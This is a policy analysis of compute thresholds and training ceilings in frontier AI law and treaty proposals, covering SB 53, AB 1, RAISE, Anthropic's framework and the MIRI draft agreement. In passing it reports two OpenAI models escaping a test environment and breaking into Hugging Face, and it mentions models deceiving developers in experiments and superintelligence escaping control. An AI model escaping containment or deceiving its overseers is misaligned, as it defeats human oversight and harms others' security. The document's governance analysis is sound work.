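The break-in fits the ordinary meaning of "losing control" very well, but not the legal definition, because nobody is reported to have died or been hurt. It also came nowhere near the scale of a catastrophe. The remaining possibility is that it counts as deception. A lawyer could argue that models that escape a test environment have deceived their developer, and that this shows a higher risk of catastrophe. Another could answer that getting past a security control isn't deception. This probably explains why Bauer-Kahan's office thinks the question is open while the state doesn't.

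All four definitions cover only frontier models, so the compute threshold could also have excluded the incident. If the two models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, OpenAI would have had no duty to report even a fatal accident involving them. OpenAI has not published the models' training compute, so outsiders can't tell whether they fell below the threshold. The harm definition alone is enough to explain the state's position, and a lower compute threshold would not have made the break-in reportable.

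Under the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act, by contrast, a developer should report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days, even if nobody is hurt. It is less clear how far this applies to a model that the developer is still testing internally and hasn't put on the European market.

OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August 2026 to strengthen it. The company wants developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. Its proposed definition of a serious incident depends on what the model does, such as getting past another organisation's security and exposing confidential information, and doesn't require an injury. An expert cited in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) thinks such rules might also help OpenAI stay ahead,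 because smaller competitors would find them harder to afford.

### AB 1

By November Newsom wanted stricter rules too. A report from his administration recommends mandatory safety standards, independent testing and wider incident reporting. According to the announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the report also recommends giving the state power to order a dangerous model shut down and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors without human input. SB 1047 had included both baseline standards and a shutdown power. Newsom still calls his veto of that bill "the right decision at the time" (Lost Coast Outpost, *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?*, 2026).

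Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would change who is covered and what they have to report.

| | SB 53 | AB 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of a frontier model | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Who has the strictest duties | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Frontier developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research |
| Deaths or serious injuries that make a risk catastrophic | More than 50 | One |
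| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 24 hours |
| Time to report if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | 1 hour |
| Outside oversight | None required | State-assigned evaluators inside the largest developers |

The lower compute threshold would cover many more models. Most of the additional developers can probably afford some paperwork, since they can pay for a training run of that size. The research-spending test would exempt the smaller ones from the heaviest duties.

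Replacing revenue with research spending matters for a well-funded laboratory that spends, say, $2 billion a year on research and sells nothing. Under SB 53, the laboratory would be exempt from the strictest duties until it had customers. AB 1 would impose those duties as soon as the laboratory trained a large enough model.

AB 1 would also widen the definition of a critical safety incident to include the escapes of summer 2026. Under this definition and the lower compute threshold, OpenAI would very probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in within a day. Developers would have to assess each frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally as well as before releasing it, which matters because the models in that incident had not been released.

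The bill would let the Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders, for example to contain an incident or make a company disclose information about it. According to Mowshowitz, the bill would also treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. He strongly supports the bill but expects the legislature to fix some technical problems.

The legislature can take up AB 1 in January 2027. Wiener supports covering more companies, and California's Attorney General is a co-sponsor. Newsom is about to leave office, so the next governor would decide whether to sign or veto the bill.

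### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's RAISE Act was at first broader than California's SB 53. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have covered some models distilled from a frontier model, even if their own training took much less than 10²⁶ operations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident in New York, compared with the usual 15 days in California. CSIS notes that RAISE, unlike most similar frameworks, does not protect whistleblowers.

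Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, which Ziosi counts among those inspired by SB 53. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, groups the three state laws together because all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. AEI considers mandatory transparency the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. AB 1 would take California well beyond transparency by adding resident evaluators and emergency orders.

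Congress has not enacted a compute threshold. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to put models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations through a federal testing programme before release. A new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then must be reintroduced.

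A federal law could also override the state thresholds. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft with support from both parties, would block for three years state and local laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that nobody has introduced the draft, but that its current text could conflict with some of California's proposed rules on testing and controlling AI development. If Congress passed it before setting its own threshold, American developers could for a time have fewer compute-based duties at home than in Europe.

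## Is a compute threshold a good way to choose which developers to regulate?

A government can't check every AI model for dangerous abilities, so it needs an easy way to decide which to check first. Most of the laws described above use training compute for this, with the main threshold at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. Whether that is sensible depends on how much the law then requires of developers above the threshold.

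### The case for compute as a filter

Heim and Koessler say training compute has six useful properties. The most important, and the one they expect people to dispute, is that risk tends to rise with compute. More compute tends to produce a more capable model, which can do more harm if someone misuses it or if it pursues the wrong goals. A more capable model will also attract more users, who will rely on it for more important work, so its failures will do more damage. In a footnote, Heim and Koessler concede that better models also make fewer mistakes and are harder to trick, and that nobody can yet say which effect is larger.

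The other five are the practical advantages that drew regulators to compute: it is easy to measure, hard to reduce without weakening the model, known before training starts, open to outside checks and proportional to cost. Compute also stays useful for longer than a test score, because models soon master any given test. It is harder to manipulate too, because a company could make its model do worse on one test without weakening it much. Because the figure is known early, a law can require precautions during training, such as guarding the parameters against theft. Heim and Koessler assume a low rental price of $1.80 an hour for an H100 chip. At that price, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $70 million and one of 10²⁵ about $7 million.

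Parts of this case are weaker than they were in 2024. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to count only pre-training compute, because scaling laws describe pre-training, fine-tuning added little compute, and developers fine-tune a model too often to measure it every time. Reinforcement learning now takes a much larger share of training compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* warns that if reinforcement learning keeps adding so much ability per FLOP, a model trained with a fraction of the threshold compute could far exceed the abilities that lawmakers had in mind.

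Still, Heim and Koessler give the threshold a limited role. They agree with Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute is a crude proxy for risk, but think Hooker overlooks what a threshold is for. In their scheme, crossing the threshold mainly means that the government learns about the model and the company has to put serious effort into understanding its risks. Test results then determine which safeguards the model needs. A law can require a few precautions from the start, as long as the developer may drop them if they prove unnecessary.

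Other regulators also use thresholds to decide what to examine more closely, rather than to determine whether there is harm. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether the concentration of a pollutant exceeds a set level, and carries out a full study of the ecological risk only if it does. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks they create.

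From these examples and their own argument, Heim and Koessler conclude that the cruder a measure is, the less burdensome and more provisional the duties attached to it should be. They also think that most AI law shouldn't depend on compute. A biased hiring program can harm job applicants, and a model can infringe copyright, however little compute it took to train them.

Governor Newsom commissioned the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. In it, Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" tools. Their strength is that they specify whom a law covers, which every law must do. Their main defect is that rapid changes in technology and society can make either the chosen number or the quantity it measures unsuitable.

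The report recommends that each threshold suit the policy's aim, so the three duties it mentions (disclosure, outside assessment and incident reporting) needn't share one. A duty to report incidents might reasonably depend on how many people use a model, but a duty to prevent theft has to apply before the model has any users, when compute is one of the few things anyone can measure. *Trust but Verify*, the 2026 follow-up by lead writer Scott Singer and a dozen co-authors, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's policy for years.

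### Missing dangerous models and catching harmless ones

Any compute threshold will miss some dangerous models and cover some harmless ones. Lowering it means missing fewer dangerous models but covering more harmless ones. A simple calculation can show how far to lower it, depending on how much harm each kind of error does.

Take the models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, which a law would newly cover if it moved its threshold from the higher figure to the lower. Let p be the chance that one of these models would cause a disaster if nobody examined it, r the chance that examining it would prevent the disaster, H the damage, and c the cost of examining one model, to the developer and the government together. The lower threshold is worth having if

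p × r × H > c

Suppose that examining a model costs $1 million and would prevent half of all disasters, and that a disaster does $1 billion of damage, the amount in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The lower threshold then breaks even if one in 500 examined models would otherwise cause a disaster, even though the other 499 examinations would be false alarms.

If the law instead requires evaluators to work inside the company, and this raises the cost to $20 million per model, the break-even point rises to one model in 25. This supports Heim and Koessler's view that stricter duties should come with a higher threshold. Arguments about whether 10²⁵ is too low often remain unresolved because the two sides are assuming different duties.

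The formula doesn't account for how few people in government can examine an advanced model. If the same staff have to examine five times as many models, they will examine each one less well, which lowers r for every model, including the most dangerous. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) raises this objection to thresholds that cover more and more models over time.

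Nobody has a good estimate of p, but the number of models is easier to predict. Epoch AI knew of 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP by about mid-2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed that level by the end of 2028, three to nine times as many. An agency that hired enough staff for the lower number would be badly overstretched at the higher one.

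These are counts of models, and there are fewer developers. A company that releases ten models needs only one safety framework and one system for reporting incidents. The lower threshold therefore creates less work if most duties apply to the company than if each model needs its own examination.

A threshold of 10²⁶ operations keeps the number of covered models manageable, but it would miss most of the Claude models released in 2026 if McCandlish's account of their training compute is right. A threshold of 10²⁵ would cover any of them above that level, as well as models from developers that can afford only a tenth as much compute. The leading developers' training compute grows tenfold about every 17 months. If other developers' compute grows at the same pace, a law that keeps its threshold at 10²⁶ will cover much the same developers as one set at 10²⁵, about a year and a half later.

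### Should the threshold rise or fall over time?

Lawmakers updating a compute threshold have good reasons both to raise it and to lower it. Dean Ball, a policy writer and co-author of the paper on entity-based regulation, described this problem shortly after the veto of SB 1047 in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. Falling prices are a reason to raise the threshold, to spare smaller companies, but better training methods are a reason to lower it. To illustrate the better methods, Ball notes that models with 8 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4 on important benchmarks within 18 months.

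The trends reported earlier show roughly how far apart these aims are. Each year, AI chips deliver 49% more performance per dollar, the compute needed for a given test score falls about 3.5-fold according to Mertens and colleagues, and the leading developers' training compute grows fivefold. A threshold starting at 10²⁶ FLOP would have to move as follows.

| What the threshold should keep constant | Change each year | Level after two years (FLOP) |
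|---|---|---|
| The capability of the weakest model covered | Divide by 3.5 | 8.2 × 10²⁴ |
| The number written in the law | None | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| The cost of the smallest run covered | Multiply by 1.49 | 2.2 × 10²⁶ |
| The distance from the largest runs | Multiply by 5 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ |

After two years, the highest of these levels is about 300 times the lowest. A government worried about a particular danger, such as help with making a pathogen, has reason to follow the first row, because the danger doesn't shrink when someone else trains a larger model. But by then a run at that level would cost less than $4 million, so the threshold would no longer exempt small developers. A government that mainly wants early warning of new abilities could follow the last row and deal with a handful of companies.

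Heim and Koessler also argue that the threshold should rise if experience shows that the models it covers pose little risk. They add that it might need to change as more people try to misuse AI, or as society gets better at defending itself. An agency can review these factors every year, but it needs the legal power to change the threshold, which California's legislature kept for itself when it passed SB 53.

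### The dispute over 10²⁵

In 2025, Anthropic supported SB 53 and its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It also approved of the law's exemptions for startups and smaller companies, which it considered less likely to develop powerful models. In June 2026, it published a framework for a federal law with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations (Anthropic, 2026). That law would cover only developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

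The company based these numbers on how much training it currently thinks a potentially dangerous model requires. It expects that amount to fall, and suggests the law might later need a threshold based on capabilities. Until then, a government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Covered developers would have to test their models for four kinds of risk (biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and automated research), publish the results and hire independent evaluators. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the law would apply to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta.

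In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said in a statement that the bill translated the framework's ideas into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026)). The next day, David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, attacked the compute threshold. He wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)).

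Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had appealed for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports two objections. The first is that the leading models take about 10²⁷ FLOP, so the threshold is a hundred times too low to pick them out. The second is that much of the compliance cost is the same for small and large companies, so the rule would help big laboratories against their smaller competitors.

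The fixed costs of complying with regulation weigh more heavily on developers with smaller training budgets. If testing, outside review and paperwork cost $3 million a year, they would add 30% to the cost of a $10 million training run, which is about the price of 10²⁵ FLOP, but only 0.3% to the cost of a $1 billion run.

This objection is weaker against Anthropic's June proposal, because a company with a $10 million training budget would probably not meet either of the size tests. If a bill keeps those tests, a startup can train a model of any size and stay exempt until it earns or spends a great deal. The objection becomes stronger over time, as Sacks's word "eventually" suggests. As training gets cheaper, many established software companies will be able to afford a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, and those that sell AI features could pass $500 million in "AI-derived revenue" without developing models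 near the frontier. The compute threshold would then exclude hardly anyone, and coverage would depend on the size tests. The annual review could correct this if the agency used it.

The claim that 10²⁵ FLOP is a hundred times below the frontier also depends on which models count as the frontier. It may be right for the largest runs. But according to McCandlish, some Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is less than ten times the proposed threshold. A threshold near 10²⁷ would not have covered them. Anthropic's proposal would also bring more of its own models under regulation than SB 53 does, so the proposal is hard to explain as an attempt to burden only its competitors.

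Many safety advocates disliked the draft for reasons that a better compute threshold would not address. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in Congress, and might make it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model. Mowshowitz likewise objects to the draft's limits on state laws and on the government's power to block models.

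*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks prefers product liability to a system of government approval. Companies would pay for the damage their products cause, so the law would need no compute threshold. Heim and Koessler agree that liability shouldn't depend on compute, but they see it as an addition to early oversight. Liability gives the government no information before an accident, and a company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

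### Relative thresholds and company size

A law could cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. If that run were Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold would be about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The threshold would rise automatically as the leading developers used more compute, so the number of covered models should grow more slowly than under a fixed threshold.

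The weakness of tying the threshold to the largest training run is that a model's legal status would depend on what other companies do. If a rival completed a run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10²⁶, and a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would immediately stop being covered, although it would be just as dangerous as before. Developers also keep their compute figures secret from each other, so they couldn't work out the threshold. A regulator would have to collect the figures in confidence and publish the threshold.

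Revenue and research spending are easier to check, because companies already keep audited accounts. But a laboratory can build a dangerous model before it has any revenue. Research spending is an earlier sign, but a threshold based on it can exclude capable developers that spend little. The Chinese company Z.ai spent $216 million on compute for research in the year to mid-2025, and would probably have been well below a threshold of $1 billion for all research spending.

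Dollar thresholds also go out of date. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, so a $1 billion threshold for research spending might well have excluded it that year. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent almost $10 billion on compute. The framework would adjust its revenue threshold for inflation, but the industry is growing far faster than prices.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

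Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to cover companies instead of models. They propose basing coverage on a company's total yearly spending on AI research or on compute, and they have in mind the five to ten American firms that work at the frontier. They point out that the United States has long regulated banks and insurers as whole companies, because financial products change too quickly for regulators to regulate each one separately.

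They accept that laws have to use proxies, but consider training compute a poor one. Their main example is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024 that outperformed many larger models at mathematics and programming. It almost certainly took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so SB 1047 would not have covered it. A law that covered OpenAI as a company would have applied regardless of how much compute was used to train the model.

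They also expect training compute to get harder to define. Future models may keep learning while people use them. If all that use counts as training, every popular model will eventually cross the threshold, and the threshold will no longer separate strong models from weak ones. If it doesn't count, a model could learn a great deal after its official compute total has stopped rising.

Automated research makes it harder to decide which models a compute threshold should cover. Suppose that a company uses a regulated model to discover a much more efficient design, then trains a new model with that design below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the law should cover the new model because a covered one helped to invent it, and what should happen if people did half the work. Lawmakers could set a rule, but states might set different ones, so a model could be regulated in one state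 and exempt in another. Companies would also have a reason to plan their training so that their models fall outside the definitions, and officials would then have to spend time auditing FLOP counts instead of looking for dangers.

Some risks involve the whole company rather than any one model. For example, a spy can steal valuable research secrets, or an employee can sabotage safety systems. Rules that apply to the whole company can address these risks, as well as those from models it uses internally and never releases.

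A spending threshold works best while dangerous models come only from large companies. The evidence on algorithmic progress and distillation suggests that this won't last, since a small firm can copy much of what a leader discovered at great expense. AI research spending also needs a legal definition. Officials would have to decide whether a car maker's work on self-driving counts, and whether to combine the budgets of companies with the same owner. Accountants have more experience with such questions than anyone has with counting synthetic data toward a compute threshold. But a foreign developer that publishes its model's parameters might not show its accounts to American officials.

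Ball and Ramakrishnan want the company's size to decide whom the law covers, but they don't rule out rules about particular models, such as required tests. Their proposal is more compatible with Heim and Koessler's than it first appears, because both would use a rough measure to choose what to examine and more careful methods to decide what to do.

### Combining the tests

Measured capability would indicate danger better than compute or company size, but test results come too late and take too much work to serve as a first filter. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that experts still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. For example, researchers have seen models deceive their developers in experiments, but disagree about how well this predicts how models behave outside experiments.

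A law can also combine several measures, covering developers that meet all of them or developers that meet any one. Anthropic's framework covers only large companies that develop large models, which brings in fewer harmless models but misses any dangerous model from a small company. Covering developers that meet either test would catch more dangerous models, but also many more harmless ones. Heim and Koessler suggest adding capability tests to identify the most capable models, or the number of users to identify the most widely used.

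Four imaginary developers show how the choices differ. A large laboratory spends $20 billion a year on AI research, and its biggest model took 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. A startup spends $60 million and has trained a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A car maker spends $1.5 billion on self-driving research but has never used more than 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP on a model. A small firm with a budget of $30 million has distilled a model that is very good at hacking, using 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Neither the startup nor the small firm earns much.

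| Rule | Large laboratory | Startup | Car maker | Small firm with a hacking model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Covered | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| Within a factor of ten of Grok 4 | Covered | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| More than $1 billion on AI research | Covered | Exempt | Covered | Exempt |
| Anthropic's combination | Covered | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |

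The 10²⁶ threshold does not cover even the large laboratory, which is a serious fault now that such developers may exist. The choice between the other rules depends mostly on what the law would require of the startup. Telling the government about its model and reporting accidents would cost the startup little, so a threshold of 10²⁵ for every developer is defensible for those duties. Paying independent evaluators and writing frequent risk reports could cost as much as its training run, which is a good reason to add a company-size test for these heavier duties. SB 53 and AB 1 both have these two layers of duties.

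No rule in the table covers the small firm. A lower threshold of 10²⁴ would, but it would also cover the car maker and many harmless models that cost about $1 million to train. A better way to deal with such a case is the European Commission's power to move a model that falls below the threshold into the stricter group after a warning from its scientific experts. But somebody must first notice what the model can do, and by then the firm may have published the parameters.

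## Could a ceiling on training runs hold back dangerous AI?

A training ceiling is meant to stop anyone from training a dangerous model at all, so unlike a filter, it has to work the first time. Most people who propose one worry that superintelligence, AI far smarter than humans at every mental task, could escape human control for good.

### The MIRI agreement

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles for an agreement led by the United States and China. It defines superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so the draft presumes that any unauthorised training above its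 limits is an attempt to build superintelligence.

| Training | Rule | Cost at the limit, at Grok 4's price |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or oversight | $10,000 |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden | $1 million |
| Post-training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden | $100,000 |

A developer in the middle band would have to show the treaty's technical body its code, its data and an estimate of the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, after checking that the code used only methods on an approved list. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also allow exceptions, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

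Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take. They therefore chose a ceiling at which the models of 2025 seemed safe, with some room for better methods. DeepSeek-V3, which was near the leading models at the time, took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than three times the limit. The lower threshold is high enough that hobbyists won't cross it by accident. They say all these numbers are only guesses.

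The limit on post-training deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download the parameters of many of them. A treaty can't recall those copies, but it could stop people from improving them much. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training, or roughly 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP, so the limit would have stopped DeepSeek from turning its existing model into a reasoning model that way. It would have prohibited even Meta's ordinary fine-tuning of Llama 3.1-405B, which took 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

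### Why the draft also restricts chips and research

Inspectors can't enforce a limit on FLOP if they don't know where the chips are. Countries would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a monitored facility, although large data centres could stay where they are. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. An unmonitored cluster of that size, using 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation, would take 7.3 days to reach the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the ceiling of 10²⁴.

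Owners could keep using monitored chips to run existing models. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards. The treaty's governing council, initially just the United States and China, could limit how many chips factories make each year.

The draft restricts research because better methods would otherwise make the other rules ineffective. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. To provide the same protection, inspectors would then have to find clusters a third as large each year, and eventually monitor home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate they cite, the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' worth of progress.

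The draft would ban or closely control research into better AI chips, better general training methods, and training spread over many small sites. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Each country would set up an agency to enforce the ban, and inspectors could interview researchers and track where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But they estimate that some 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences and that millions know the basics.

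They call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but cite nuclear weapons as a precedent. Since 1946, American law has treated information about making nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it. The precedent is imperfect because someone who knows how to build a bomb still needs uranium, which is hard to get, while someone with a much better training method might need only a small number of ordinary chips.

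### Other proposals

Two years before the MIRI draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) set out a draft treaty for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) gives its proposed threshold as 10²¹ FLOP and lists other proposals at 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. The highest of these is 10,000 times the lowest, which suggests that experts don't know where the danger begins.

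The highest of those figures comes from the campaign group PauseAI. Al Ramiah and colleagues, whose "pause button" would build limits into chips, also give 10²⁵ FLOP as an example of an initial ceiling. They suggest that their expert panel track a broad set of capability tests and adjust the ceiling whenever a model reaches a given score with less compute than the previous best. This could keep the permitted level of capability roughly steady, but the panel would adjust the ceiling only after somebody had trained a more efficient model.

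Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, proposes limiting both training and running speed. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) would cap the total compute behind a model's output at 10²⁷ FLOP and an AI system's running speed at 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The speed limit addresses a danger that a training ceiling does not, since a finished model becomes more powerful if its owner runs it faster or combines many copies. But the limit is loose, because it allows the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at full speed, enough to run ten million copies of a model with 100 billion active parameters at 50 tokens a second each.

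Aguirre can accept a training ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times higher than MIRI's, because he intends it only as a last barrier against runaway superintelligence. He relies on strict legal liability and licensing to control systems closer to human level. When he proposed the ceiling, no existing model had used that much training compute, but the largest models of 2026 are probably close to it.

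*Keep the Future Human* counts compute more strictly than the European Commission does, because it includes the compute used to train a distilled model's teacher in that model's total. The MIRI draft's definition of a training run doesn't mention teachers, so a developer could use an existing large model to teach new ones that stay below the ceiling.

### How fast does a fixed ceiling erode?

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to limit underground nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons. Scher and colleagues cite that treaty as a precedent for a numerical limit. But unlike the damage done by a kiloton, which stays the same, what a given number of FLOP can achieve increases as training methods improve.

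Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year. After t years, a run at the ceiling C can produce what would once have taken

C × g^t

The permitted capability has gained a factor of ten in compute terms when g^t = 10, which happens after

t = log 10 / log g

With g at 3, that takes 2.1 years. The table repeats the calculation for other estimates of algorithmic progress.

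| Estimate of g | Years to a tenfold gain | Years to a hundredfold gain | Original compute that a 10²⁴ FLOP run can match after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (Ho and colleagues, with Whitfill's correction) | 3.3 | 6.6 | 3.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 2.5 (Ho and colleagues) | 2.5 | 5.0 | 9.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 3.0 (Scher and colleagues) | 2.1 | 4.2 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ |
| 3.5 (Mertens and colleagues, shared progress) | 1.8 | 3.7 | 5.3 × 10²⁶ |
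| 7.1 (Mertens and colleagues, smallest model from a major developer to reach a low score) | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.8 × 10²⁸ |

The hundredfold column matters because, by McCandlish's account, some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which is less than a hundred times MIRI's ceiling. If methods kept improving 3.5-fold a year, a training run under the ceiling could match those models in less than four years.

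Ruiloba Portilla's figure of 73-fold a year measures the falling cost of running models, not of training them, so it doesn't belong in the table. Using it as g would give a tenfold gain about every six months.

All these rates come from a period in which developers could train models as large as they could afford. A ceiling might slow progress, because small models have often learned from larger ones and nobody could train new, larger teachers. It might also slow progress because some methods help more at larger scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found. But developers who couldn't use more compute would have a strong reason to work on efficiency instead. Nobody has measured g under a ceiling, so the parties to a treaty would have to start with a guess and correct it later.

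### Models that already exist

A limit on new training does not restrict models that people can already run. Scher and colleagues therefore want a halt before anyone trains a dangerous model. As of August 2025, they thought running existing models would probably do little to bring superintelligence closer.

That judgement was made before two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The break-in doesn't show that either model could threaten humanity, but governments would need to reassess the judgement before relying on it. If existing models could do AI research largely by themselves, inspectors would have to examine what people used them for. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how difficult this would be, and expect it to get harder the longer governments wait.

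Extra inference compute also weakens the ceiling from the start. On some tasks it can replace a tenfold increase in training compute, which is equivalent to losing the first 2.1 years of protection if g is 3.

### A method that needs little compute

Human learning suggests that MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP could be enough to train a very capable system. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes the same amount of computation. Estimates for the brain vary enormously, so the match is partly luck. But if the figure is about right, a program that learned as efficiently as a person could reach human level in a legal training run. Forethought also estimates that better software could eventually raise effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude. At a threefold gain each year, that would take about 25 years,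 by which time a fixed ceiling would do little to limit AI capabilities.

Brain-like AI could arrive sooner and be harder to detect. Byrnes expects researchers to need about ten H100s to develop it, which would fall within the draft's exemption for small clusters. Running it could take even less hardware. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* gives a 75% chance that one high-end gaming PC from 2023 could run a human-level system.

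The MIRI draft lets the treaty body extend the research ban to brain-inspired AI and other alternatives. Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would fail if a low-compute method succeeded, and that a few researchers working on ordinary computers would be hard to detect. This seriously limits how much protection a ceiling can offer, but it is a weak reason to reject one, because without a ceiling somebody could discover the same method and immediately use it with far more compute.

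### Chips that pile up

If factories kept making chips during a halt, and the world's AI computing capacity kept growing at its recent rate of 2.6-fold a year, that capacity would be about 120 times larger after five years. When the halt ended, developers could jump straight from training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP to runs larger than any before the halt, without the intermediate models that might have shown researchers what to expect.

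A country could also use its chips to break the agreement. A data centre with 100,000 H100s running at 35% utilisation could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 33 days. Smaller violations wouldn't need a special data centre. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that cloud customers can already rent, at short notice, enough chips for a run of about 10²⁴ FLOP.

Scher and colleagues considered destroying existing chips and closing the factories, after which a country that wanted to cheat might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this because people benefit from running today's models and because they think inspectors can monitor the chips well enough. Their draft instead reduces the stockpile by banning research into better chips and letting the governing council limit production. A country that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and hand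 over or disable its large clusters.

The production limit is optional in the draft, but the objection is hard to answer without it. The rule on withdrawal would be difficult to enforce against a determined government. North Korea, for example, left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, but leave them out of the draft.

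If the halt ended by agreement, governments could avoid a jump by raising the ceiling in steps. If they tripled it every six months, it would rise from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP in a little over three years, which would leave time to test models at each level. This approach would not help if the agreement collapsed.

### Countries outside the agreement

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody else did, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. A ceiling therefore has to cover nearly every country that could obtain enough chips.

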